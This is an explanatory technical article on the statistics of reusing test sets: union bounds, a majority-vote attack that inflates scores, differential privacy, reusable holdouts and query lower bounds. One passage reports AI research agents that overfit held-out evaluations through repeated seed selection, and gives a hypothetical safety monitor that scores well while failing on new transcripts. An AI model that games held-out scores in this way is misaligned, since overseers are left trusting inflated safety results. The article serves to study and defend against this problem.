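# Formal limits on dynamic benchmark rounds and repeated test-set reuse

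## What goes wrong when a test set is scored many times?

A test set, or holdout, is a sample of items that model builders keep out of training. They use it to estimate a model's population accuracy, which is its expected accuracy on a new item from the same distribution. Population risk is the corresponding error rate. The builders run the model on each test item and report the fraction of outputs that match the correct labels. The overfitting gap is the difference between this score and the population accuracy. A model that gets 90% on the test set and 84% in the population has an overfitting gap of six percentage points.

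Researchers tend to keep a good test set for years and score many models on it, and most of those models are influenced by the scores of earlier ones. The statistics behind a test score account for the number of models but not for this influence.

Take one model first. Suppose the test set holds n independent items and the builder finished the model before anyone scored it on them. Each item is then like a toss of a coin whose chance of heads is the population accuracy, and the score is the share of heads. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how far the score can stray:

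$$\Pr\big(|\text{test score} - \text{population accuracy}| > \alpha\big) \le 2e^{-2n\alpha^2}$$

Here α is the tolerance, the largest acceptable error in the answer. With n = 10,000 and a 5% chance of failure, solving for α gives √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points.

Now suppose there are k models, all finished before anyone sees a score. The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. This is the union bound, and it multiplies the right-hand side by k:

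$$\Pr\big(\text{some score is off by more than } \alpha\big) \le 2k\,e^{-2n\alpha^2}$$

For 10,000 models and 10,000 items, the margin is about 2.5 points. This is less than twice the margin for a single model, because the margin depends on k only through its logarithm. For a million models, it would be 3.0 points.

Even this is pessimistic. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) replaced Hoeffding's inequality with exact binomial probabilities for ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark. They calculated that its 50,000 validation images are enough to score 257,397 models of 75.6% accuracy, all to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality with the same inputs allows about 550. If researchers had chosen all their ImageNet models before seeing any scores, they would have taken a long time to reach the higher limit.

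### When a query depends on earlier scores

They did not write them down, of course. They tried something, looked at the score and tried something else.

In the theory of this process, the analyst is the person, research community or AI agent that chooses what to score. A query is a request for a score, and the mechanism is the rule that turns the test set and a query into the answer the analyst sees. The simplest mechanism returns the exact score. A query is adaptive if its content depends on earlier scores from the same test set. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, express this dependence by making the model submitted in round t a fixed function of all earlier models and answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, began the formal study of adaptive queries by asking how many of them a mechanism with n test items can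 answer within a given tolerance.

Hoeffding's inequality requires a model that is independent of the test items. Adaptive queries break this condition because the analyst chooses the model partly from earlier scores on the same items. A union bound over the k queries made does not fix the problem. As Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) noted in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, corrections for multiple testing work when the whole list of hypotheses is known and independent of the holdout. For an adaptive analyst, that list has to include every query the analyst would have made had the scores come out differently, so it is longer than k.

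That list is very long because a test set of n items can produce n + 1 different scores. Mania and colleagues count (n + 1)<sup>k−1</sup> queries that an analyst following a fixed rule for k rounds might ask. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to k. With n = 10,000, the union bound then gives a margin of 6.6 points after ten queries and 21 points after a hundred.

A weak guarantee doesn't prove that repeated scoring gives wrong answers, since the bound might be loose. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) gives an example where the second answer is already far from the population value. The analyst can ask for the average of any function with values between 0 and 1, and the mechanism returns the exact average over the test set. The analyst designs the first function so that the low-order digits of its average encode every item in the test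 set. The second function equals 1 on those items and 0 on everything else. Its average is 1 on the test set but close to 0 on the population, for any reasonably spread-out distribution.

Smith grants that this looks contrived. Restricting queries to right-or-wrong scores doesn't rule it out, but does make it harder for the analyst. How much harder depends on how the analyst uses the scores.

### Reporting the best of k scores

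The mildest form of test-set reuse is to score many models and report the highest score. If 1,000 models guess at random on 10,000 items with balanced yes-or-no labels, each has a population accuracy of 50%, and a single score has a standard deviation σ of half a percentage point. Some models will score above 50% by chance, and the researchers will report the highest of these scores.

Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) bounds its average by σ√(2 ln k), which is 1.9 points here. For independent normal scores, the bound becomes nearly exact as k grows, but at k = 1,000 the actual average is about 1.6 points.

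Their general result replaces ln k with the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the noisy scores, which measures how much the noise determined the choice. If the analyst picks a model without looking at the scores, both the mutual information and the bias are zero. The mutual information reaches its maximum, ln k, when the analyst picks the top scorer among k equally good models. Real cases often fall in between, because a model that is far better than the others scores highest regardless of the noise.

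The union bound still covers this kind of selection, because the winner was on the fixed list from the start. The effect also grows very slowly with the number of models. A million coin-flipping models would raise the best score by at most 2.6 points on average. If analysts only reported the maximum, a test set of decent size could be reused almost indefinitely.

### Combining what the scores reveal

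The serious damage occurs when the analyst also uses the scores of the losing classifiers. Suppose the balanced binary labels are unrelated to the items, so that no classifier can beat 50% in the population. The analyst then proceeds as follows.

1. Build k classifiers that label items at random. (A classifier can do this by hashing the item, so that it always gives the same item the same label and also has a label ready for items nobody has seen yet.)
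2. Submit each one and write down its score.
3. Flip every classifier that scored below 50%, swapping its yeses and noes. A score of 49.4% becomes 50.6%.
4. Submit the majority vote of all k.

Each raw score is 50% plus noise, with standard deviation 1/(2√n). After the flips, a classifier's margin over 50% is the absolute size of its noise. For normal noise, this margin averages √(2/π) standard deviations, or about 0.4/√n. With 10,000 test items, each classifier in the vote is right on a given item about 50.4% of the time.

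That is a feeble advantage, but all k voters have it and their errors are independent. Count a correct vote as +1 and a wrong one as −1. One voter then contributes 0.8/√n on average, with a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. Over k voters the average total is 0.8k/√n and the standard deviation is √k. The signal grows with k and the noise only with its square root, so the majority is right on a test item with probability

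$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.8\,k/\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{k}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For n = 10,000 this gives 60% after 1,000 queries and 79% after 10,000.

On a fresh item, the vote is still a coin toss, because the analyst chose the flips using scores on other items, and those scores carry no information about this one. Population accuracy stays at 50%, so the overfitting gap accounts for the whole gain in test score.

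| Queries k (n = 10,000) | 95% margin, k models fixed in advance | Bound on average inflation, best of k | Test accuracy of the majority vote | Population accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 1.5 points | 53% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 1.9 points | 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 2.1 points | 79% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 2.8 points | 2.4 points | 99% | 50% |

This attack uses very little adaptivity, since only the final vote depends on earlier answers. The analyst can fix all k random classifiers before seeing any results, and with 95% confidence each of their scores is within the margin in the second column. An auditor who checked the first 1,000 scores one by one would find nothing wrong with them. Dwork and colleagues had already observed in 2014 that a single round of adaptivity is enough to make plain averages unreliable.

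The union bound still holds for the vote if it covers every classifier the vote could have produced. The analyst makes k yes-or-no decisions about flipping, so there are 2<sup>k</sup> possible classifiers. For k = 1,000, the bound gives a margin of about 19 points, which is larger than the actual gap of 10 points. For k = 10,000, the margin is 59 points, so the bound is correct but useless, because a coin-flipping model could gain at most 50.

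Blum and Hardt published a version of the attack that discards the losing submissions, which leaves about half the queries unused, and proved that its gain is of order √(k/n). They were mainly concerned with competitions on platforms such as Kaggle, where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and watch a public ranking. In their simulation, 4,000 labels determined the public score and 8,000 stayed hidden. The final vote's public score was badly biased, and the vote did no better than chance on the hidden labels. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places does not stop the attack, which works even when scores are accurate only to about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points in this case.

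The vote does slightly better if each voter is weighted according to its score, as in Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. The boosting algorithm AdaBoost combines weak classifiers into a strong one in much the same way. In the calculation above, weights proportional to each margin change the 0.8 to 1, which raises the two test accuracies to 62% and 84%. The order of growth is still √(k/n), which is the worst case for binary labels and exact scores, up to logarithmic factors.

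*Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) points out that, in the worst case, answering k queries with exact scores on the whole test set guarantees no more than splitting the set into k pieces and using a new piece for each query. Splitting is valid, but it leaves few items per query. With a 10,000-item test set, 100 queries would get 100 items each, giving a single score a margin of error of about 14 points, and 10,000 queries would get one item each.

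Analysts don't submit random classifiers, but they do use the other steps of the attack, and not necessarily to cheat. Smith describes an analyst who measures how well each feature predicts the label, keeps the features that beat 50% and combines them by vote, which is a crude form of ordinary feature selection. Mania and colleagues compare the attack to selectively ensembling models. In an older example, Freedman's paradox, a statistician picks out the variables that look significant, fits a regression to them on the same data, and finds convincing relationships in pure noise. However, honest analysts start from models that already work and resemble one another, and heavily reused benchmarks have in practice shown far less overfitting than √(k/n), as Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) found across more than one hundred Kaggle competitions.

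### Remedies, and an analyst that does not get tired

The mechanism can add noise to its answers, so that the same items support more adaptive queries than they would with exact scores. It can also give less feedback, for instance by answering only when a submission beats the best so far. Organisers can instead change the items. In a dynamic benchmark, they replace or add items in rounds, usually with items that current models fail. They can also write a generator, a program that produces new test items from templates and random parameters, and draw a new test whenever they want one.

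How much this matters depends on k. Human teams rarely make k very large, but an AI research agent, which proposes methods and runs experiments itself, can. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes an agent that edits a training script, trains a model, asks for feedback on it from a held-out set, and decides what to try next. In the terms above, the agent is an analyst making adaptive queries as fast as its computing budget allows.

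Some of these agents already optimize safety scores. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes experiments in which agents built on the company's model Claude trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. One run against deception involved more than 150 attempts. Anthropic then tested the best methods on benchmarks it had withheld from the agents. An earlier project shows why this was a sensible precaution. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, and let them submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the cycle. One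 cycle is best-of-k selection, which adds a point or two to the score on a large test set. From the second cycle on, the models are trained using an earlier winner, so the agent could not have listed them before seeing any scores.

Suppose such an agent is building a monitor, a classifier that labels transcripts of a model's behaviour as safe or unsafe, and can score it on 1,000 labelled transcripts, half of them unsafe. The majority-vote formula gives a test accuracy of 96% after 5,000 queries, but the monitor would still do no better than chance on new transcripts.

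## How many adaptive queries can one test set answer accurately?

The majority vote succeeds because the mechanism returns exact scores. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues showed that a mechanism can answer far more adaptive queries if it deliberately returns slightly inaccurate scores. Theorists work out how many more by studying a game between the mechanism and the analyst.

1. The mechanism receives n items, drawn independently from the population. The analyst doesn't see them.
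2. The analyst names a function that gives every possible item a value between 0 and 1. To ask for a model's accuracy, the analyst uses the function that equals 1 where the model is right and 0 where it is wrong.
3. The mechanism returns a number.
4. The analyst reads it and names another function, until there have been k of them.

These functions are statistical queries. The mechanism succeeds if, with high probability, all k answers are within α of the population averages. Closeness to the test-set averages does not count, since a mechanism could achieve that by returning exact scores. The analyst can follow any strategy, including one designed to make the mechanism fail, so a guarantee holds however the analyst uses the scores.

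If the analyst fixes all k queries in advance, exact scores on about n = 1/α² items are enough, apart from a factor of log k. For adaptive queries, the obvious safe method is to use a new block of items for each query, which requires k/α² items. Analyses from 2015 and 2016 showed that adding noise to the scores of a single test set reduces this requirement to √k/α². In November 2026, a mechanism in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduced it further, to √k/α + 1/α².

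| Method | Items needed, without constants and logarithms | With α = 0.02 and k = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, queries fixed in advance | 1/α² | 2,500 |
| New block for each adaptive query | k/α² | 12.5 million |
| One test set with noisy scores | √k/α² | 177,000 |
| Mechanism of Gribelyuk and colleagues | √k/α + 1/α² | 6,000 |

The last column is good for comparing growth rates and bad for planning a benchmark, because the missing factors can be enormous.

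### Differential privacy

Noise helps because an attack like the majority vote adds up thousands of deviations, each only about half a percentage point on 10,000 items. Normal noise with a standard deviation of two points hides most of that, and after 10,000 queries it cuts the vote's gain from 29 points to about 8. The analyst could average the noise away by repeating a query, but each repetition uses up another query.

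That calculation covers one attack. To cover all of them, Dwork and colleagues used differential privacy, a definition that computer scientists had developed to protect people whose records are in a database. Let S and S′ be two test sets that differ in a single item. A mechanism M is differentially private with parameters η and δ if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(S) \in O] \le e^{\eta}\,\Pr[M(S') \in O] + \delta$$

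If δ = 0 and η = 0.01, swapping one item for another changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.01. A positive δ allows rare exceptions to this bound.

A mechanism can achieve this by adding Laplace noise, whose density is proportional to e<sup>−|z|/b</sup> with scale b. Swapping one of n items moves an average of values between 0 and 1 by at most 1/n. That shift changes the density of the noisy answer by a factor of at most e<sup>1/(nb)</sup>, so η is 1/(nb). With 10,000 items and a noise scale of one percentage point, η is 0.01 for a single answer.

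Smith stresses two properties that make the definition suitable for adaptive queries. The first is that anything computed from private answers is itself private, as long as the computation has no other access to the test set. This includes the analyst's next query, regardless of how the analyst chooses it, so the mechanism's designer doesn't need a theory of how analysts behave.

The other property is that privacy degrades slowly as answers accumulate. If each of k answers has parameter η₀, the simplest bound for all of them together is kη₀. A better one, for a small positive δ, is roughly

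$$\eta_{\text{total}} \approx \eta_0\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}$$

Some answers make S look slightly more likely than S′ and others do the reverse, so the evidence partly cancels. Like the distance covered by a random walk, the total evidence from k answers therefore grows roughly in proportion to √k instead of k.

### From privacy to accurate answers

Differential privacy limits how much the answers depend on any one test item. Dwork and colleagues proved a transfer theorem showing that this also limits overfitting.

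Suppose the analyst has read some private answers and picks a query f. Now imagine a second run in which a fresh item replaced one test item, x, before the first query. In that run, x is a random member of the population and had no influence on the choice of f, so on average f(x) equals the population average of f. The two runs differ in only one item, and privacy makes every choice of f almost as likely in one as in the other, so in the real run f(x) can exceed the population average by at most e<sup>η</sup> − 1 + δ on average. This bound holds for every test item, so it also holds for the test-set score. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0, the average overfitting gap is at most about one percentage point.

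Some experts already knew this as folklore, but it only bounds an average over many runs, and the game requires all k answers to be right in a single run. The theorem gives a high-probability bound for a single run. When δ = 0, having η ≤ α/2 and at least 12 ln(4/β)/α² items is enough to keep the test-set average of the analyst's query within α of its population average, except with probability β. The required number of items grows only logarithmically in 1/β, so β can be small enough to cover thousands of queries without many more items.

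A second proof in the same paper uses Bayes' rule to show that private answers hardly change the odds of one possible test set against another. The analysis is therefore almost the same as if the test items had been drawn after the analyst had made every decision.

With the noise method, an answer can be wrong because of the noise or because the query overfits, and both errors have to stay below about α.

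- To limit overfitting, the total η has to be about α.
- To keep the total at η over k answers, the noise scale has to be about √k/(nη), which is √k/(nα).
- To keep this noise below α, n has to be at least about √k/α².

The 2014 bound was slightly worse. Raef Bassily and colleagues improved its α<sup>2.5</sup> term to α² with a sharper proof of the transfer theorem.

### A mechanism that reweights its items

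In that calculation, α limits the result in two ways, because the noise has to be small and the test-set average has to be accurate before the mechanism adds any noise. Gribelyuk and colleagues dropped the second requirement. A mechanism can let the test-set average overfit somewhat and report a better estimate instead of a noisy version of that average.

Suppose the total η is a constant like 1/4, well above α. The noise scale is then about √k/n, and keeping it below α takes only √k/α items. The plain test-set averages may now be wrong by much more than α, but the mechanism's designers proved that one set of nearly equal weights on the test items would make the weighted averages accurate for all k queries at once.

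Given the full record of queries and answers, some kinds of item are more likely to appear in the test set than in the population. Weighting each item by its probability in the population divided by its probability given the record cancels this bias. Survey statisticians correct unrepresentative samples in a similar way. Privacy keeps the ideal weights between e<sup>−η</sup> and e<sup>η</sup>, apart from rare exceptions that the proof excludes, so no item needs an extreme weight.

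The reference weights can't be calculated without knowing the population, but the mechanism can move towards them by correcting its errors. It starts with equal weights and answers each query with the weighted average. If a check finds the answer too low, items with high values on that query gain weight, and if the answer is too high, they lose weight. A non-negative quantity measures how far the current weights are from the reference weights. It starts at η² or less and falls by an amount of order α² with every correction, so there can be only about η²/α² corrections, however many queries the analyst makes. For constant η and α = 0.02, that is of order 2,500.

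A separate hidden block of items could do the checking, provided its own averages stay accurate. A standard tool called AboveThreshold compares a noisy discrepancy with a noisy threshold and reveals only whether the discrepancy is larger. Successful checks therefore add little to the privacy loss, which depends on the number of failures. But with 1/α² failures and a checking block that needs η of about α, the block has to hold 1/α³ items, or 125,000 in the example, which would eliminate most of the gain.

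The solution is a stack of blocks in which the checkers learn too. For each query, the mechanism works as follows.

1. It compares the predictions of neighbouring blocks, starting at the bottom.
2. If two neighbours disagree by more than a threshold, it adjusts the weights of both to bring their predictions together, with a smaller adjustment for the upper block. It then starts again from the bottom.
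3. When all neighbours agree, it releases the bottom block's prediction with some noise.

The top block keeps equal weights throughout. With each level up, the privacy parameter η halves and the permitted number of corrections falls by a factor of four. A block's size must grow with the square root of its number of corrections, divided by αη. The square root and η both halve, so their ratio stays the same and every level needs a block of size about 1/α². The number of levels grows only like log(1/α). Only the bottom block releases k numbers to the analyst, so no other block needs the additional √k/α in size.

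The designers verified their results in Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

### What the omitted factors amount to

This theorem does not justify a 6,000-item test set, because the full bound multiplies √k/α + 1/α² by a constant and by the fifth power of a logarithm. For 5,000 queries, a two-point tolerance and a 5% chance of failure, the logarithmic factor alone is about 870,000. With the block sizes given in the proof, the same inputs require 14 blocks of more than 10<sup>15</sup> items each.

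If each query gets a new block of test items, Hoeffding's inequality gives the required block size with all constants included. Each block needs about 15,300 items, or 76 million for 5,000 queries. The 2014 noise theorem, with its own constants, requires more than three billion. Sharper proofs have since lowered that requirement, and the constants in the 2026 proof are probably far from the best possible. Still, if an organiser relied on the constants in these two papers, the crudest method, a new block for each query, would need the fewest items for 5,000 queries.

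Quadrupling the number of queries k quadruples the number of items needed with new blocks but only doubles it with noise, so the difference matters when k is large. For a fixed tolerance, the number of items grows with the square root of k under both the new mechanism and plain noise. The new mechanism's advantage is in how that number depends on α.

### Why the limit is about n² queries

If √k/α items are enough for k queries, n items can answer about (nα)² queries. With 10,000 items and a two-point tolerance, that is 40,000 queries, again ignoring the omitted factors. For a fixed tolerance, the number of queries grows as n². Computationally efficient mechanisms can't beat this growth rate in general. Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no such mechanism can answer much more than n³ adaptive queries. Steinke and Ullman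 (2014) then lowered the limit to order n², which adding noise can achieve, in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*.

Both proofs use fingerprinting codes, a technique against film piracy. A studio hides a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy. Some customers then combine their copies into a pirate version. At each marked position they can choose any mark found in their own copies, so if all their copies have the same mark there, the pirate version has it too. A fingerprinting code is a set of patterns that still lets the studio trace a member of the group from the pirate version.

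In the query game, the possible items correspond to customers and the n test items to pirates. Steinke and Ullman use a population of 2,000n possible items and let queries take values from −1 to 1. Each query marks every possible item +1 or −1, and the mechanism's answer corresponds to the mark on the pirate copy. If all the marks are +1, the population average is 1 and an accurate answer must be positive. The analyst varies the share of +1 marks from query to query, so the mechanism can't stay accurate without using its test items.

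This dependence reveals which items are in the test set. The analyst keeps a running total for each possible item, which rises when the item's mark agrees with the answer and falls when it doesn't, adjusted for the share of +1 marks. Accurate answers have to follow the test items as a group, so the items' combined correlation with the answers is at least some constant per query, and a typical test item contributes about 1/n of it. After k queries, that item's total has risen by about k/n, while chance moves every total by about √k. The test items therefore stand out when k/n exceeds √k, which means k exceeds n². Adding noise to the answers doesn't remove the correlation, because any answers that remain accurate must still follow the test items.

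Once the analyst identifies a test item, all later queries take the value 0 on it, so it is useless to the mechanism. Eventually the mechanism has almost no useful items left and gives a badly wrong answer. Hardt and Ullman ran a new code of about n² queries for each item they recovered, or about n³ queries in total. Steinke and Ullman used an interactive code, which continues after each discovery and finds the whole test set in order n² queries.

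The mechanism receives the entire function, so it might evaluate the function on items outside its test set and compute the population average directly. To prevent this, the analyst builds a secret key into every possible item and encrypts each item's mark with that key. The mechanism holds only the keys of its own n items. This step assumes that secure encryption exists and the mechanism has limited computing power. But if items are long enough to contain keys of about n² bits, the encryption is unbreakable and the limit also applies to mechanisms with unlimited computing power.

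The result also holds when the mechanism's answers may be off by 0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1 and may fail completely on almost half of the queries. Because the attack recovers the test items, a mechanism that answers too many queries accurately also reveals its test set.

The analyst in the attack knows the population, including its secret keys. Dwork and colleagues pointed out this assumption in 2015, and it is a real weakness, since someone who knew the population wouldn't need a test set. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Kobbi Nissim and colleagues that removes this advantage. One party chooses the population, and another, without access to its secrets, chooses the queries. Answering many more than n² queries is still hard. This limit is still for the worst case, and most model builders behave nothing like the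 analyst it assumes.

The n² figure requires independent items, so it is too optimistic for many real benchmarks, where test sets often contain several questions about the same document or many variants of one problem. Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, showed that when items are correlated, no mechanism that works by adding noise to the test-set averages can answer more than order n queries. This limit holds even if the analyst may ask only queries whose averages would be reliable if the queries were fixed in advance. In their example, the test set consists of a small number of distinct elements, each repeated many times, and an attacker's queries identify these elements one after another.

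### Small known domains

The n² limit also depends on a large domain (the set of all possible items), because the attack needs enough items to hide secret keys in. If n is much larger than the domain size |X|, each item appears in the test set at close to its true frequency, so every query gets an accurate answer whatever the analyst does.

A mechanism that has a list of the domain can also exceed n² queries with far fewer items than that. A method called private multiplicative weights estimates the probability of every possible item and answers queries from these estimates. It privately compares each answer with the test set and updates the estimates only when it finds an error. For a fixed tolerance, the number of queries it can answer grows like exp(n/√log |X|). Cohen and colleagues report that Xin Lyu and Kunal Talwar proved in 2025 that this is the best possible rate.

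Gribelyuk and colleagues combined the method with their own and reduced the number of test items needed to √(log |X|)/α², times powers of log k. For a survey with 20 yes-or-no questions, which has about a million possible responses, and α = 0.02, the formula gives about 9,300 items if the powers of log k are ignored. This is smaller than √k/α once there are more than about 35,000 queries, and beyond that point extra queries require almost no additional items.

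The difficulty is computing time, which grows with the size of the domain. A domain of a million entries is easy to store, but there are 10<sup>400</sup> possible 100-word texts from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so the exception is useless for most language benchmarks.

*Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) describes a case that avoids this problem. The mechanism can sample from a known distribution, and no item is more than 1/λ times as likely in the real population as in the known one. For instance, λ is 1/2 when the source of inputs is known and the yes-or-no labels are unknown. The mechanism then runs efficiently, and the number of items it needs grows only with log k as queries are added. But that number also grows with 1/(λα⁴), which is 12.5 million for λ = 1/2 and α = 0.02. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the mechanism would need fewer items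 than ordinary noise only after about 25 million queries.

### Fewer rounds of adaptivity

A more practical way to limit the effect of adaptivity is to restrict how often the analyst can react to the scores. If the k queries are split into r batches, and the analyst fixes each batch before seeing any of its answers, the analysis has r rounds of adaptivity. Queries all fixed in advance form one round, the majority-vote attack uses only two, and an analyst who reacts to every score uses k.

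Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, show how the worst error depends on the number of rounds, r. With exact scores, going from one round to two raises the error from order √(log k/n) to order √(k/n). Calibrated noise reduces it to k<sup>1/4</sup>/√n for any number of rounds. If the organiser knows r in advance, a mechanism designed for that number of rounds can achieve r√(log k)/√n, which is much smaller when r is small and k is large. An older bound from Dwork and colleagues is tighter still, with an error of √(r log k/n), so keeping the error to α takes about r log k/α² items.

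When the organiser knows where each round begins, they can use a new block of items for each round and return exact scores. The queries in a round depend only on earlier answers, which came from other blocks, so they are independent of the items that score them. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then bound the error of every score. For α = 0.02 and 5,000 queries in total, each block needs about 15,300 items, including constants and logarithmic factors. Two rounds therefore need 31,000 items, and ten need 153,000. With only one query per round, the same guarantee needs 76 million.

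If the boundaries between rounds are unknown, the mechanism can look for signs of overfitting. Dwork and colleagues' algorithm answers from one block and privately compares each answer with a separate detection set. When the two disagree noticeably, it discards the block and moves to the next, so an analyst who adapts without overfitting uses up no blocks. The reusable holdout, Thresholdout, relies on a similar comparison. The constants for the block algorithm are again large. With ten rounds in the same example, the formula calls for about 400 million items.

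Liu and colleagues compared several mechanisms on analyses with few and many rounds. One two-round analysis measured the correlation of 400 attributes with a label, then asked a final query based on all the results. Splitting the data gave the lowest error for this analysis. In another, each of 400 steps depended on earlier answers, and adding Gaussian noise reduced the error. To help analysts choose a mechanism, they built AdaptFun, a tool that traces which queries can depend on earlier answers by examining an analysis's code before it runs. The tool uses the longest chain of dependent queries to set an upper limit on the number of rounds.

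AdaptFun needs the complete analysis as a program. An AI research agent that decides what to try after each result has no such program, so it is safest to assume that every query starts a new round. The organiser can reduce the number of rounds by holding back scores. If the agent must submit 500 models before seeing any of their results, 5,000 queries take ten rounds, and the 153,000 items are enough.

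## How does a reusable holdout work, and does it need random noise?

A mechanism that adds noise to every score uses up some of its privacy budget on every query, including the many where the test score is close to the training score. A model that gets 91% on its training data often gets about 91% on the test set. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed a general approach they called a reusable holdout. Their version of it, Thresholdout, gives out test-set information only when the two scores differ noticeably.

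### The procedure

The analyst can use the training set freely but can access the test set only through Thresholdout. The organiser chooses a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B. Before the first query, Thresholdout adds Laplace noise of scale 2σ to T. It then handles each query as follows.

1. If the budget is below 1, it refuses to answer.
2. Otherwise it computes the query's average on the training set and on the test set, and takes the absolute difference.
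3. It draws new noise of scale 4σ and adds this to the noisy threshold.
4. If the difference is no larger than the result, it returns the exact training average. The budget stays the same.
5. If the difference is larger, it returns the test average plus noise of scale σ, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is four percentage points and the noise is small. A monitor gets 91% on the training transcripts and 89% on the test transcripts, so Thresholdout returns 91%. The analyst could have computed that number from the training transcripts, and learns only that the test score is near it. Another monitor gets 97% on the training transcripts and 84% on the test transcripts. That gap exceeds the threshold, so Thresholdout returns roughly 84% and the budget falls by one.

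### Why only disagreements cost anything

This accounting method is called the sparse vector technique. Its basic building block is AboveThreshold, which Gribelyuk and colleagues used for their checks.

Replacing one of the n test items changes every difference that Thresholdout compares with the threshold by at most 1/n. If the original test set produced a run of a thousand agreements, the altered set would have produced the same run had the threshold noise been larger by 1/n and all the other noise the same. When the threshold noise has scale 2σ, that larger value is almost as likely as the original, with the two likelihoods differing by a factor of at most e<sup>1/(2σn)</sup>. The same bound holds for a run of any length, because one small shift in the threshold noise preserves every agreement.

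The disagreement that ends the run needs another shift. Its comparison noise has to move by up to 2/n, to make up for both the altered difference and the raised threshold. At scale 4σ this costs another factor of e<sup>1/(2σn)</sup>. The noisy test average that Thresholdout then returns costs e<sup>1/(σn)</sup>. Each disagreement thus adds 2/(σn) to the privacy parameter η, and a full budget adds up to

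$$\eta = \frac{2B}{\sigma n}$$

The number of agreements doesn't appear in this formula. It has only a logarithmic effect, because more comparisons give the noise more chances to cause a false alarm. Dwork and colleagues proved that the total number of queries can grow exponentially with n, as long as fewer than about n² of them are disagreements. A mechanism that adds noise to every answer can handle only about n² queries in total.

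### Setting the threshold, the noise and the budget

A larger noise scale σ reduces how much each disagreement adds to η but causes more false disagreements. With 10,000 test items, a threshold of four points and a σ of one point, a disagreement adds only 0.02 to η, but the comparison noise is as large as the threshold. About one query in five would trigger a false disagreement even if the training and test averages were identical. If σ is a tenth of a point, false disagreements almost never occur, but each real one adds 0.2 to η. At η = 0.2, the privacy guarantee only limits the average overfitting gap to about 22 points.

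A very large test set solves this. For a tolerance of α, the theorem sets T to ¾α and σ to α/(96 ln(4k/β)), where β is the permitted chance of failure. With a two-point tolerance, 5,000 queries and a 5% chance of failure, its constants require about 50 million test items per unit of budget, so a budget of 100 would take five billion. As with the noise theorems, using a new block for each query would take fewer items, 76 million in total.

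Once the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops answering and the organiser has to supply a new test set. The theorem also guarantees that, with high probability, the budget lasts until B queries have had training averages more than α/2 away from their population averages. An analyst whose models generalise well can therefore keep making queries almost indefinitely.

That condition suits simple statistical models better than large neural networks, which can score near 100% on their training data. If every model does, the training and holdout scores disagree on nearly every query. The proof doesn't need the first guess to come from the training set, though. An organiser can take it from a separate set of held-out items, or use a one-sided version that uses up budget only when the training score is too high. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) notes that the Ladder mechanism is a more accurate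 variant for public leaderboards.

### The experiment with random labels

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on an analyst who selects features and then combines them. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 test items, each with 10,000 attributes drawn from a normal distribution. The labels were coin flips, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data.

The analyst measured each attribute's correlation with the label on the training set and the test set. An attribute passed if the two correlations had the same sign and both were at least 1/√n in size, which is one standard deviation. The analyst then combined the passing attributes with the largest training correlations into a voting classifier. With 500 attributes and an ordinary test set, the classifier averaged more than 63% accuracy on both sets over 100 runs, but its accuracy on fresh data was 50%.

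The majority-vote calculation predicts this figure. By chance, about 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks, and their test correlations average about 1.5/√n. A vote of 500 such attributes is right on a test item with probability Φ(1.5√(500/10,000)), or 63%. The analyst used the test set only to confirm what the training set suggested, as careful researchers often do.

With Thresholdout, the test set no longer helped the analyst choose noise. For a typical attribute, the two correlations differed by about 0.014, well under the threshold of 0.04, so Thresholdout mostly returned the training correlation. The analyst then selected attributes that looked good in training but had ordinary test correlations. The final classifier scored well on the training set and close to 50% on the test set, and Thresholdout reported the discrepancy. When the training and test accuracies are within four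 points, Thresholdout's answer can be off by as much as four points.

In another version of the experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal, each with a mean of 0.06 in the direction of the label. The best possible classifier adds up those 20 and is right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout, without overfitting to the test set.

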